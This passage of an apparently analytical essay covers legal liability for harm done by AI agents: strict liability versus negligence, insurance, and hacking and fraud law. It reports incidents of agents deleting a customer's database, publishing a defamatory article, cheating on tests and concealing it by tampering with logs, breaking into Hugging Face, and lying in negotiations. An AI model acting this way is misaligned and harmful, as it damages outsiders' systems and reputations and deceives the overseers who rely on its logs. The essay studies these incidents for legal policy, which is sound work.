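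When two defendants are liable for the same loss, many legal systems make each owe the victim the full amount, a rule called joint and several liability. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the difference from the other. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a court holds the developer 70% responsible and the owner 30%. If the owner is bankrupt, the victim can still recover the full $100,000 from the developer. Some American states have abolished or limited this rule. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim would get $70,000.

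Jurors may also blame the AI system, which cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used a mock-jury experiment to examine what happens to the system's share of the fault when jurors have to reassign it. Three participants considering a case about a leaked manuscript gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system itself. If the company took on all of the system's share, its own would rise to 55% and the victim would lose nothing more. If the victim, company and user split the system's share in proportion to their existing fault, the victim's share would rise to nearly 12% and the victim's compensation would fall.

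The effect can be much larger in the many American states where a claimant who is mostly at fault recovers nothing. Suppose a jury blamed PocketOS for 40% of its loss, Cursor and Railway together for 40%, and the agent for 20%. If the court added the agent's share to Cursor's, PocketOS could recover 60% of its loss. If the court added that share to PocketOS's, because the agent was working for PocketOS, PocketOS would be 60% at fault and would recover nothing. Judges could avoid this by asking jurors to divide the fault only among people and companies.

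Contracts can move the cost again through an indemnity, in which one business promises to cover another's losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that such a contract divides the cost between provider and owner but does not affect the claim of the person harmed. A developer that has paid a victim $100,000 might therefore recover all of it from a small customer that accepted an indemnity in the developer's standard terms. Interface argues that businesses that use AI systems often bear too much of the cost because they have little bargaining power. Indemnities can also favour the customer. Several large developers have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. They have offered less protection against losses caused by their agents' actions, perhaps because those losses are harder to predict.

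A court can therefore hold a developer liable as the cheapest avoider, but a contract can then shift the cost to somebody who could have done very little to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bills would void such terms. A milder rule would let businesses divide the cost between them, but not let a developer pass on the cost of its own carelessness.

### When the party who could prevent the harm cannot pay

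Once a developer has let anyone download a model, the person running a copy is usually the cheaper avoider, but may have no money.

Sharkey finds some support for suing the developer in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp v DeVries* (2019), a maritime case. Manufacturers had supplied ships' equipment without asbestos, and others later added asbestos parts that made sailors ill. The US Supreme Court held that the original manufacturers could have a duty to warn, because they were often better placed to know the danger of the finished machine. Sharkey suggests that, similarly, the maker of an image generator may have to warn people or add safeguards if it learns that users are retraining it on child abuse images. But if the model is downloadable, new safeguards would protect only against people who had not yet downloaded it, and a warning would not stop people who intend the abuse.

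Interface observes that each handover in a chain of agents adds to the people who might be responsible for a harm. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent for a price, and the supplier's agent might pass part of the job to a third agent, which damages a stranger's server. The stranger may be able to identify only the third agent, or only the shop. Joint liability would let the stranger sue whichever business they could find, but it would be hard on a shop that didn't know the third agent existed. A fairer rule might make a business liable for any agent to which its own agent delegates work, unless it can name that agent's owner. Businesses would then have a reason to keep the records that a victim needs.

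Rathbun's owner shows the limits of all these rules, since nobody can sue a person they can't identify. Interface suggests identity labels for agents and a register of the most autonomous ones, and Weinstock has proposed something like a dog collar. Anyone can see when a car has no number plate, but an agent without a label may look like a person, so websites would have to check that their unlabelled visitors were human. That would inconvenience everyone and make it harder to use the internet anonymously. Shambaugh's project already required a human contact for each contribution, and the agent submitted its code anyway. Labels would help most with careless owners who are willing to obey the law, and would do little about owners who want to hide.

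### Insurance

Identifying an AI agent's owner is not enough to compensate victims if the owner has no assets. A business could set up a separate company to run its riskiest agents, take out the profits each month and leave nothing for victims to claim. Courts rarely make the people behind a company pay its debts.

Compulsory insurance would cover harm that owners can't pay for, if somebody checked that they had it. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to take out insurance or post a bond (a sum set aside for claims) before their agents can be certified. The developer of a hosted model could refuse access to uninsured businesses, or insure all its customers and include the premium in its price. But nobody can check whether a person running a downloaded model at home is insured.

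Insurance might also prevent some of the harm. Jotwell reports Sharkey's view that insurers can collect information about risk from all their policyholders and use it to set premiums. An insurer could charge more for an agent with a record of cheating in tests, or for an owner who gives it unrestricted passwords. But agents are harder to insure than cars, because car accidents happen mostly independently of one another, while a faulty update to a popular model could cause thousands of claims in the same week. Some losses could be too large for any insurer to cover. Chen and colleagues, who studied the best liability rules for AI products, conclude that liability alone cannot deal efficiently with extreme risks and that regulation may do better.

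From January 2026, American insurers could also add optional exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts standard terms for much of the industry. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes only the last category, which would still leave a business without cover if its agent published an article like Rathbun's. Verisk's standard policy already excluded electronic data from its definition of property, so a firm in PocketOS's position would need separate cyber insurance.

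Some specialists were instead starting to offer cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy is useful if a chatbot deteriorates, but less useful if an agent had a small chance of doing something disastrous from the start. Before making insurance compulsory, a legislature would have to make sure that suitable policies were available.

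### Compensation funds and legal personhood

A compensation fund can pay victims whom insurance does not reach. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Motor insurers finance it and ultimately pass the cost on to their customers. A similar fund for AI, financed by a levy on developers, would be the only remedy discussed here that could help someone like Shambaugh while the agent's owner remained anonymous. Claimants would need to prove that an AI agent had caused their loss, or people would blame untraceable agents for losses that had other causes. Careful developers would also subsidise careless ones unless the levy depended on each developer's record.

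Herbosch thinks society might bear part of the cost of AI harm through insurance schemes or subsidies, because AI systems can benefit people who pay nothing for them. For example, a developer can learn from one car accident how to prevent others. The argument is reasonable for medical AI and self-driving cars, but the deletion of PocketOS's database had no obvious benefit to the public.

A more radical proposal is to make the AI system itself liable. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (Rachum-Twaig, 2020) examines how liability should work when a robot's acts are almost inherently unforeseeable and no person seems to be behind them. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons that can own property and be sued. A victim would sue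 the system and collect from money held in its name.

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission advised against legal personhood for AI systems, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Shrestha collects further objections. Victims may get little satisfaction from a judgment against a machine that feels no guilt. Courts could order an owner to modify, disconnect or delete the system, but these punishments do not seem to give the system any reason to behave better. The most serious objection is that developers would test their systems less thoroughly if the systems were liable instead.

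Somebody would also have to provide the money. If an agent has $50,000 in its account and does $2 million of damage, its victims lose $1.95 million, just as they would with an undercapitalised company. The law could require a deposit large enough to cover likely claims, but a bond in the owner's name would protect victims equally well, and the owner would still be liable for any loss above it.

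## Whether liability without fault reduces harm

Compensation moves a loss from the victim to someone else. It prevents harm only if the prospect of paying changes what owners and developers do. Negligence law already gives them a reason to take care, so strict liability must change something besides care to prevent more accidents.

### The drive taken on a whim

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that liability without fault changes how much of a dangerous activity people do. He imagines drivers who take all the care the law requires but still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, a careful driver owes the pedestrian nothing, so he will take a trip even if it is worth less to him than the danger it adds for pedestrians. Under strict liability, he drives just as carefully, because accidents cost him money, but he also stays at home when a trip is worth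 less to him than the added risk of an accident.

Let *x* be the level of care and *y* the amount of the activity. Let *a(x, y)* be what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the cost of care, and *l(x)* the expected loss to other people from each unit of it. Society then gains *a(x, y) − y·l(x)*. A strictly liable person pays the whole loss and so gains the same amount, which makes that person's best choice also the best for society. Under negligence, a careful person pays none of the loss, gains *a(x, y)*, and so does too much of the activity.

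When the injurer is a business, the effect comes through prices. If careful taxi firms have to pay for the pedestrians they injure, they raise their fares and people take fewer taxis. A company selling the work of AI agents would similarly raise its prices, and its customers would stop buying the work they valued least.

Courts could treat excessive use as carelessness, but Shavell thinks they rarely do because they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. Logs could show a court how many tasks an AI agent had run, but the court would still have to judge what each task was worth.

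In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) criticises American courts for usually reserving strict liability for uncommon activities. The argument about drivers supports him, since unnecessary driving does more damage when more people drive. On this view, developers and owners should not escape strict liability merely because AI agents have become popular.

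### The 10,000 tasks again

In the earlier invented example, a business had an agent carry out 10,000 tasks a year. After it added an approval step, outsiders' expected losses were still $50,000 a year, or $5 per task, and reasonable care did not require more. Suppose each task earns the business $3 after all its costs, including the approval step. Under negligence, the business keeps the $3 and continues, making $30,000 a year while outsiders lose $50,000, which leaves society $20,000 worse off. Under strict liability, it would have to cover the $5 and would lose $2 on every task, so it stops.

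Now suppose each task also brings $4 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it. Society gains $2 per task, but a strictly liable business still loses $2 and stops.

| Per task | No benefit to outsiders | $4 benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's earnings before liability | $3 | $3 |
| Benefit to outsiders | $0 | $4 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $5 | $5 |
| Net result for society | $2 loss | $2 gain |
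| Under negligence | The owner runs the task | The owner runs the task |
| Under strict liability | The owner stops | The owner stops |

The $4 matters only if the business can't charge for it. If the people who benefit are customers, the business can raise its price by a little over $2 and continue. Repairs to free software, which MJ Rathbun's owner said the agent was meant to make, are a better example of a benefit nobody pays for. In an ordinary office, most of the benefit probably goes to the business and its customers, so Shavell's result is more likely there.

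The example also exaggerates how much work would stop, because real tasks vary in value. A strictly liable business would drop only the tasks that earn it less than $5.

A government could correct either rule. Shavell notes that negligence combined with a tax on the activity can produce the right amount of it. Here the tax would be $1 per task, which is $5 less the $4 benefit to outsiders. A business earning $3 would pay the tax and carry on. But somebody would have to estimate both the $5 and the $4, and the victims would still receive nothing.

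Courts applying negligence could also discourage the activity indirectly by demanding somewhat more care than is worth its cost. But if they demand too much, Shavell notes, people will prefer to be careless and pay for the harm, as they would under strict liability. The second safeguard in the example would cost $7 per task and prevent $5 of harm. If a court insisted on it, a business would save money by leaving it out and paying the $5. A business earning $3 per task would then lose $2 and stop, while one earning $20 would pay and continue.

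### Assumptions that could change the result

Stopping the agent reduces harm only if whatever replaces it is safer. Suppose the business gives the job to employees who, even when careful, cause $7 of expected loss per task. Strict liability that applied only to AI would then increase the harm. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, expect machine error to cause society much smaller losses than human carelessness, and conclude that encouraging the switch to robots would by itself probably prevent many accidents. That may well be true of driving, but it is less clear for office work, where a person is unlikely to delete a company's database in nine seconds.

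The owner must also expect to pay for all the harm. If the law does not compensate purely financial loss, and that loss is three-fifths of the total, the owner expects to pay only $2 per task and still makes $1. The same thing happens if victims cannot find out whose agent harmed them. A strict rule that covers only injury and property damage would therefore do little to discourage the kinds of harm agents have mostly caused so far.

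Shavell leaves out the cost of running the legal system. Strict liability allows claims against careful defendants that would fail under negligence, but each claim should cost less because nobody has to prove carelessness. If lawyers cost $20,000 for each remaining incident, the strict rule costs another $2 per task. Shavell acknowledges that his model favours strict liability at least as often as negligence, yet negligence is the usual rule in Western legal systems. He suggests that the cost of extra disputes may be part of the reason.

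### Leaving the remaining harm with the manufacturer

A standard of care may overlook spending on safety research as well as the number of tasks. Shavell points out that if courts do not consider how much a company spends on this research, a negligence rule gives the company too little reason to spend enough.

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for this problem, "manufacturer residual liability". A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

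| | Careful victim | Careless victim |
|---|---|---|
| Careful operator | The manufacturer pays | The victim bears the loss |
| Careless operator | The operator pays | The operator, the victim or both, depending on which version of negligence applies |

They are especially concerned with accidents in which a robot meets a situation nobody prepared it for, such as an unusually slippery stretch of road. Much behaviour outside the guardrails occurs in such situations. Under liability without fault, a claimant would not have to show that the developer could have foreseen the situation or that a better design existed.

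In the model, the manufacturer chooses the research spending *r* that minimizes *r + wzpL/r*, where *w* and *z* are how much the operator and the victim do, *p* is the chance of an accident when both are careful, and *L* is the loss. The second term is the compensation the manufacturer expects to pay, which falls as research increases. The total is lowest when another dollar of research reduces expected compensation by one dollar.

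As an invented example, suppose *wzpL* is 100 when money is measured in millions of dollars. A developer that spends $5 million on research expects to pay $20 million in compensation, for a total of $25 million. Spending $10 million on research reduces the compensation to $10 million and the total to $20 million, the lowest possible. Spending $20 million brings the total back to $25 million. Without this liability, the developer would have little financial reason to do the research, because careful operators would owe nothing for accidents and would not pay extra for a safer robot.

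But the rule also leaves careful operators with no reason to use their robots less. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer charge by use, as developers of hosted models often do already. In the 10,000-task example, a developer that expected to pay $5 per task could add $5 to its price, and the owner who earned $3 would stop. But the developer can count tasks more easily than it can judge their danger. If it charged everyone the average, a business that used its agent to summarise reports would subsidise one that gave its agent access to live data.

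Guerra and colleagues prefer making manufacturers, rather than operators, pay for the remaining accidents, because they think operators would find it harder to influence manufacturers than manufacturers would to influence operators. An operator can't easily see how safe a robot is, whereas a manufacturer can measure how much the operator uses it. Published tests of how often agents cheat have weakened this argument a little, since an operator who expected to pay for accidents could now choose a safer model.

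Aviation has the opposite arrangement. In their companion paper, Guerra and colleagues describe how airlines, not manufacturers, have generally been held liable for accidents caused by autopilots. Early manufacturers protected themselves with careful disclaimers and fought claims aggressively. Today, regulators' approval of the equipment and the pilot's duty to take over also protect them. An airline can bargain with a manufacturer over safety and employs trained pilots to monitor the autopilot. A florist with a booking assistant can do neither, so the aviation rule is a poor model for small owners.

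Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. One is that gains from safety research are permanent, because nobody forgets a safer design. But a newer AI model can behave worse than an older one. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made more unauthorised attacks in simulations than two of its predecessors. Another assumption is that the manufacturer is a single company, which leaves open how companies such as Cursor and Anthropic should divide liability.

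It also assumes that the threat of liability makes all operators careful. If half the expected losses occurred under careless owners, the developer in the invented example would have to pay for only the other half and would spend about $7 million on research instead of $10 million. If a careless owner was bankrupt or anonymous, the victim would receive nothing from the developer under this rule, though ordinary product liability might still help if the system was defective. Rathbun's owner could well be an example, since leaving such an agent unsupervised was arguably careless.

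Parisi's *Liability or no liability?* extends the idea from manufacturers to other third parties. A hosting company such as Railway, which could make deletions reversible for all its customers, might be a suitable candidate. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet been able to observe their rule in practice, so its effects remain theoretical.

### Evidence from dogs and medical devices

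Dog bites should be a good test of whether strict liability reduces harm, but there seems to be no published study that properly compares bites across American states with different liability rules. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 states that make owners strictly liable by statute, while the others rely mainly on the common law. If strict liability prevents bites, people in those 36 states should suffer fewer of them, after allowing for differences in dog ownership and population.

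The available dog-bite figures show no obvious link between strict liability and injury rates. Devadas, Razulis and Shulman (2013), in *Dog Bites in Maryland and Other States*, collected hospital data for Maryland's legislature. In 2010, emergency departments treated and sent home 116 dog-bite patients per 100,000 people in Arizona and 74 in Minnesota, both of which had strict liability statutes. The rates were 128 in Vermont and 85 in Maryland, neither of which had such a statute.

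This comparison cannot show whether the statutes work. Devadas and colleagues did not set out to test the statutes. They warn that most bite victims never go to a hospital and that the records seldom show whether somebody provoked the dog. States with many bites may also be more likely to pass such statutes.

Even a good study of dog-bite liability would be only a rough guide to AI. Home insurance often pays for dog bites, which weakens the effect of liability on owners. Many owners of AI agents may have no such cover, so they could respond more strongly. But a dog's owner can train it or keep it on a lead, while the owner of a hosted model cannot retrain it.

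There is better evidence about how liability affects innovation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, seriously injured patients. After Vitek went bankrupt, many of them sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Suppliers of such materials suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued over products that other companies had designed. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares how innovation then changed in the affected technologies and elsewhere. It finds a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant effect on patenting by the suppliers' own industry, polymers.

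Like a polymer supplier, an AI model developer sells a general-purpose component to companies that use it in ways it does not control. If it became liable for everything they did, it might refuse to supply medical or financial businesses, and those businesses would lose more than the developer. But a company like DuPont could give up the implant market at little cost because it was small, whereas AI developers depend on selling access to their models. They would probably raise prices or restrict risky uses before they left the market. The study also measures innovation rather than injuries, and fewer new implants could mean fewer dangerous products, fewer useful ones, or both.

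*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), a later study by Galasso and Luo, matched product liability suits with new product launches by leading medical device firms. After litigation, both the sued firms and their competitors in the same category became less likely to launch new devices. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting.

These results suggest that a wave of lawsuits over coding agents might delay new coding agents without stopping AI research generally. They are weaker evidence about strict liability, because American claims over device designs often depend on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design. AI agents may also be harder to categorize than hip implants, since the same model can write code, answer customers and buy supplies.

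There is little to measure yet for AI developers and owners, because the ARCH Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable without fault, are only proposals. The new European product liability rules will soon allow a partial comparison, because individuals can claim under them but companies cannot. If the rules make developers more careful, harm to individuals should fall faster than harm to businesses. Researchers would still have to interpret the results cautiously, since a better model is likely to protect both groups, and people may report more incidents once they can claim for them.

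### Evidence of risk and silence about accidents

One reader of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* thought strict liability had a big advantage over negligence because it gives developers less incentive to stay ignorant of their models' dangers. A developer that has to pay whether or not it knew of a danger may as well find and fix it, although the risk of punitive damages remains.

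Guerra and colleagues expect their rule to improve the evidence about owners as well. A manufacturer that has to pay unless the operator was careless has a strong reason to build in the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. It also has more expertise than most victims and better access to the records. But the manufacturer would design the recorder, and might record the owner's mistakes in more detail than its own.

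Strict liability could, however, make companies less willing to admit their agent caused an accident. When Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems, it did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward a few days later. A company that comes forward can still argue under negligence that it was careful, but strict liability removes that defence, so admitting its part may be close to agreeing to pay. If victims could trace only one incident in four, the owner in the 10,000-task example would expect to pay $1.25 per task instead of $5, and would continue.

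Lawsuits might also discourage victims and developers from helping each other. Another reader of the same proposal suggested that technically sophisticated companies like Hugging Face prefer not to sue because they want others to keep sharing information about attacks. Strict liability would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with a penalty large enough to make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it.

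### Victims who can change what they do

Victims can prevent some accidents too. Shavell shows that no ordinary liability rule can give both injurers and victims the right incentives. Each side does the right amount of its activity only if it bears the whole loss, and they cannot both bear all of it. Reducing compensation for careless victims gives victims a reason to take care, but not to do less of whatever exposes them to the danger.

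The choice therefore depends on whose activity matters more. Shavell uses this to explain why the law imposes strict liability for wild animals and exceptionally dangerous activities. Keeping a tiger is unusual and risky, while the people it might attack are going about ordinary life. Outside victims of AI agents are usually in the same position. Nobody would want Scott Shambaugh to review fewer contributions to matplotlib, or a driver to hire fewer cars, to avoid being harmed by a badly behaved agent.

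Customers are different because they decide how often to use the agent. Shavell compares services with durable goods such as lawnmowers. If a manufacturer has to pay for all mower accidents involving careful users, the price of a mower reflects the danger, but the owner pays nothing extra for the added risk of mowing more often. A restaurant customer pays for the risk with each meal.

An agent that charges for each task resembles the restaurant. If Cursor had to compensate careful customers for every deletion and raised its price per task to cover this, PocketOS would still have a reason to avoid using the agent unnecessarily. An agent with a fixed monthly fee would be more like the mower. In either case, PocketOS would have to receive less compensation when it had been careless, or it would have less reason to secure its passwords and keep independent backups.

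### When the loss is larger than the defendant

Strict liability can even produce less care than negligence if the defendant cannot pay for the whole loss. Suppose the business with 10,000 tasks has only $1.4 million in assets, and the danger is now a rare disaster costing $5 million. Without the approval step, one task in 200,000 causes a disaster, so the expected loss is $25 per task. The step reduces the rate to one in a million and the expected loss to $5 per task. The step still costs $6 per task, so before liability the business earns $9 per task without it and $3 with it.

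Because the business can lose no more than $1.4 million, it counts only $7 of the $25, or $1.40 of the $5.

| | Owner's expected gain per task with the approval step | Owner's expected gain per task without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3 − $1.40 = $1.60 | $9 − $7 = $2 |
| Negligence | $3 − $0 = $3 | $9 − $7 = $2 |

Under strict liability, the business drops the approval step because it costs $6 and saves only $5.60 in expected compensation. Under negligence, the business keeps the step because it frees the business from all liability. Neither rule makes the business stop the activity, although society loses $2 per task with the step and $16 without it.

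The result depends on the figures, because a slightly richer business would keep the approval step under both rules and a much poorer one would leave it out under both. The example also assumes that a court can tell whether the business took reasonable care, which is harder when the danger is new. Even so, the example is a serious objection to relying on strict liability alone for small companies that run dangerous agents and for developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help only if it covered the full $5 million and the insurer charged more to businesses that left out the approval step.

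## Harmful acts that are wrongs only if someone intended them

Liability insurance pays a victim only if the policyholder is liable, and for some kinds of harm a person is liable only if they had a particular state of mind. A man who drives off in a stranger's car because it looks like his own and his key happens to fit has not stolen it. Hacking and fraud also depend on what somebody knew or intended. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and no person meant it to, there may be nobody who is legally responsible for hacking.

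*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) traces the problem to hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how a liability gap arises when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. The user did not want the crime, the developer could not predict it, and the agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. Krook is most concerned about agents that hire people. On the website RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring a Pepsi to a door in Barcelona. If the errand had been to deliver stolen goods, a courier who did not know they were stolen would have been innocent too.

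Fraud raises the same difficulty, because it requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay had pairs of AI agents negotiate software licences in 100 sessions. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to. A human negotiator who won a lower price with such a lie might be liable for fraud, but an agent's owner may not know that the agent lied.

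In American defamation law, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. He lost, partly because he had no evidence that OpenAI had either state of mind. If a court treated Scott Shambaugh as a public figure, he would have to prove the same about the agent's owner, who denies having read its article before publication.

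### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause damage by doing so. A third offence covers damage and loss that an intruder causes, even without being careless, but the intruder must still have intended to get in without authorisation. Each offence that might fit the Hugging Face break-in requires somebody to have intended the access, the damage or a fraud.

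The statute can apply to people whose programs do more than they planned. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread faster than he expected and crashed machines across the early internet. In *United States v Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI's position is different because it tried to keep its agents inside a test, whereas Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers.

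Justice Department policy adds that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they might, and that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing".

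Kajunju's argument fits later incidents better than the Hugging Face break-in, because Anthropic did not discover until August, after that break-in, that its own models had broken into a real system in January 2026. His argument also treats knowledge of a risk as knowledge of an act. A developer whose customers run 100 million tasks may be nearly certain that some agent will break into something. Under the commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, that would not usually count as intent, because the commentary limits the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small group. Otherwise every carmaker would intend the road deaths it can predict statistically. Repeated incidents are much better evidence that a developer was reckless than that it intended the harm.

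The intent requirement matters to victims because the CFAA also lets them sue. Anyone whose losses reach $5,000 in a year can claim compensation, including for the cost of responding to the break-in, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Hugging Face incurred these costs, which it may be unable to recover in a negligence claim because they are purely financial. But a victim can sue only the "violator", meaning somebody who committed the offence with the required state of mind. The CFAA also bars claims under it for negligent software design. OpenAI could cite that rule against anyone who tried to present poor guardrails as hacking.

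California's computer crime statute is somewhat easier to satisfy. It covers anybody who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody else to do so, and OpenAI did start the agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in September, also alleges that the company took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's admission that one team noticed forbidden internet access in late May gives this claim some support, but OpenAI could have known that agents had broken the rules of a test without knowing that they would enter a stranger's computers. California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but the claimant must still prove knowledge. The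 right to sue under the statute itself belongs to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, which could be a problem for LASST because it was not the victim.

California has since sued OpenAI. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported on November 16 that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the break-in on OpenAI's lack of safeguards. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". This allegation should be easier to prove than an intention to hack, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff knew about their own precautions.

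An investigation might also show that somebody knew more than the public record suggests. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, objects to treating repeated lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law. In an interview with Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, she points out that prosecutors normally start with evidence of a crime and then investigate, without waiting for all the evidence to appear in newspapers. She considers the power to dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law the strongest remedy. Dissolution would be an extreme response to one break-in, but her point about investigation is a good one, because nobody outside OpenAI can yet say with confidence what its managers understood in July.

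### What Hugging Face could still claim

Several other claims do not depend on intent, though each has its own obstacle.

| Claim by Hugging Face | State of mind it must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Intentional access without authorisation | No known person intended it |
| California's computer crime statute | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | OpenAI may not have known where its agents would go |
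| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's belongings) | Intention to interfere | No known person intended it; in California, the computers must also have suffered some harm |
| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | The loss may count as purely financial |
| Product liability | None | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them in that form |
| California's unfair competition law | Often none | A private claimant can obtain a court order or its own money back, but not damages |

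The claims that would best compensate Hugging Face for investigating and repairing the break-in require intent or knowledge, and those that require neither may not cover the loss. Stanciuc relays Weil's warning, from a Bloomberg report in October 2026, that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The warning is quite accurate for a careful developer whose agent steals data, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a careless developer whose agent caused physical damage would probably be liable in negligence.

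### The Senate hearing

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the problem. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, and Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

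Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

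Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in OpenAI's published account, it would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The victim's losses would be the same in either version, so the comparison shows how much depends on intent. It does not show that OpenAI is guilty, because the substitution adds criminal intent that the original account lacks.

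He thought victims had some remedies, and mentioned negligence, product liability, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He also praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. But he told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law", and that he would prefer clearer legislation.

One of Ohm's two proposals on compensation, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, was to amend the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already sue a human hacker under the Act, so the new right would add little unless it also dropped the need to prove that a person intended the attack. If the right covered only consumers, it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

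His other proposal was strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related attack causes serious physical injury or death. Liu reports that he would also include damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would protect the patients of a hospital whose systems an agent shut down, without requiring them to prove anyone's intent. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which suffered neither kind of harm.

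Hawley argued that AI agents are products. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he says that if somebody recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. He also said "if you break it, you pay for it", which is a different rule because a developer would pay however careful it had been. Under the recklessness rule, it would pay only if it had been reckless, which is harder to prove than an ordinary product defect. Calling agents products is a good answer to a developer that blames its agent for acting alone, since a carmaker is not excused when its brakes fail without instructions. It does not help with the hacking statute, because a defective product does not intend anything either.

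### Attributing the agent's purpose to a company

One way to close the gap is to infer an intention from what the AI system did and attribute that intention to the company behind the system. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to know what anyone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man had to sell his farm although he said he had signed the contract as a joke, because his words and conduct had seemed serious to the buyer. Courts also attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think judges should similarly ask whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without deciding whether the system has a mind.

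One proposal is to weigh factors, including the AI system's autonomy, to decide whether a harmful act was intended. Under this proposal, relevant behaviour includes persisting with a goal, changing strategy after a setback, taking the initiative within a broad instruction and pursuing objectives in an organised way. Judges and juries already infer people's intentions from such behaviour.

To see whether agents behave like this, Gervais and Nay told one to build a working web server with a login system, and sabotaged the job in 50 trials by removing components the agent needed, causing permission errors and corrupting its settings midway. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is modest evidence, since it comes from one kind of task and another AI agent ran the experiment and first evaluated the results. Persistence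 also shows only what an agent was trying to achieve, while a hacking claim needs evidence about the access itself.

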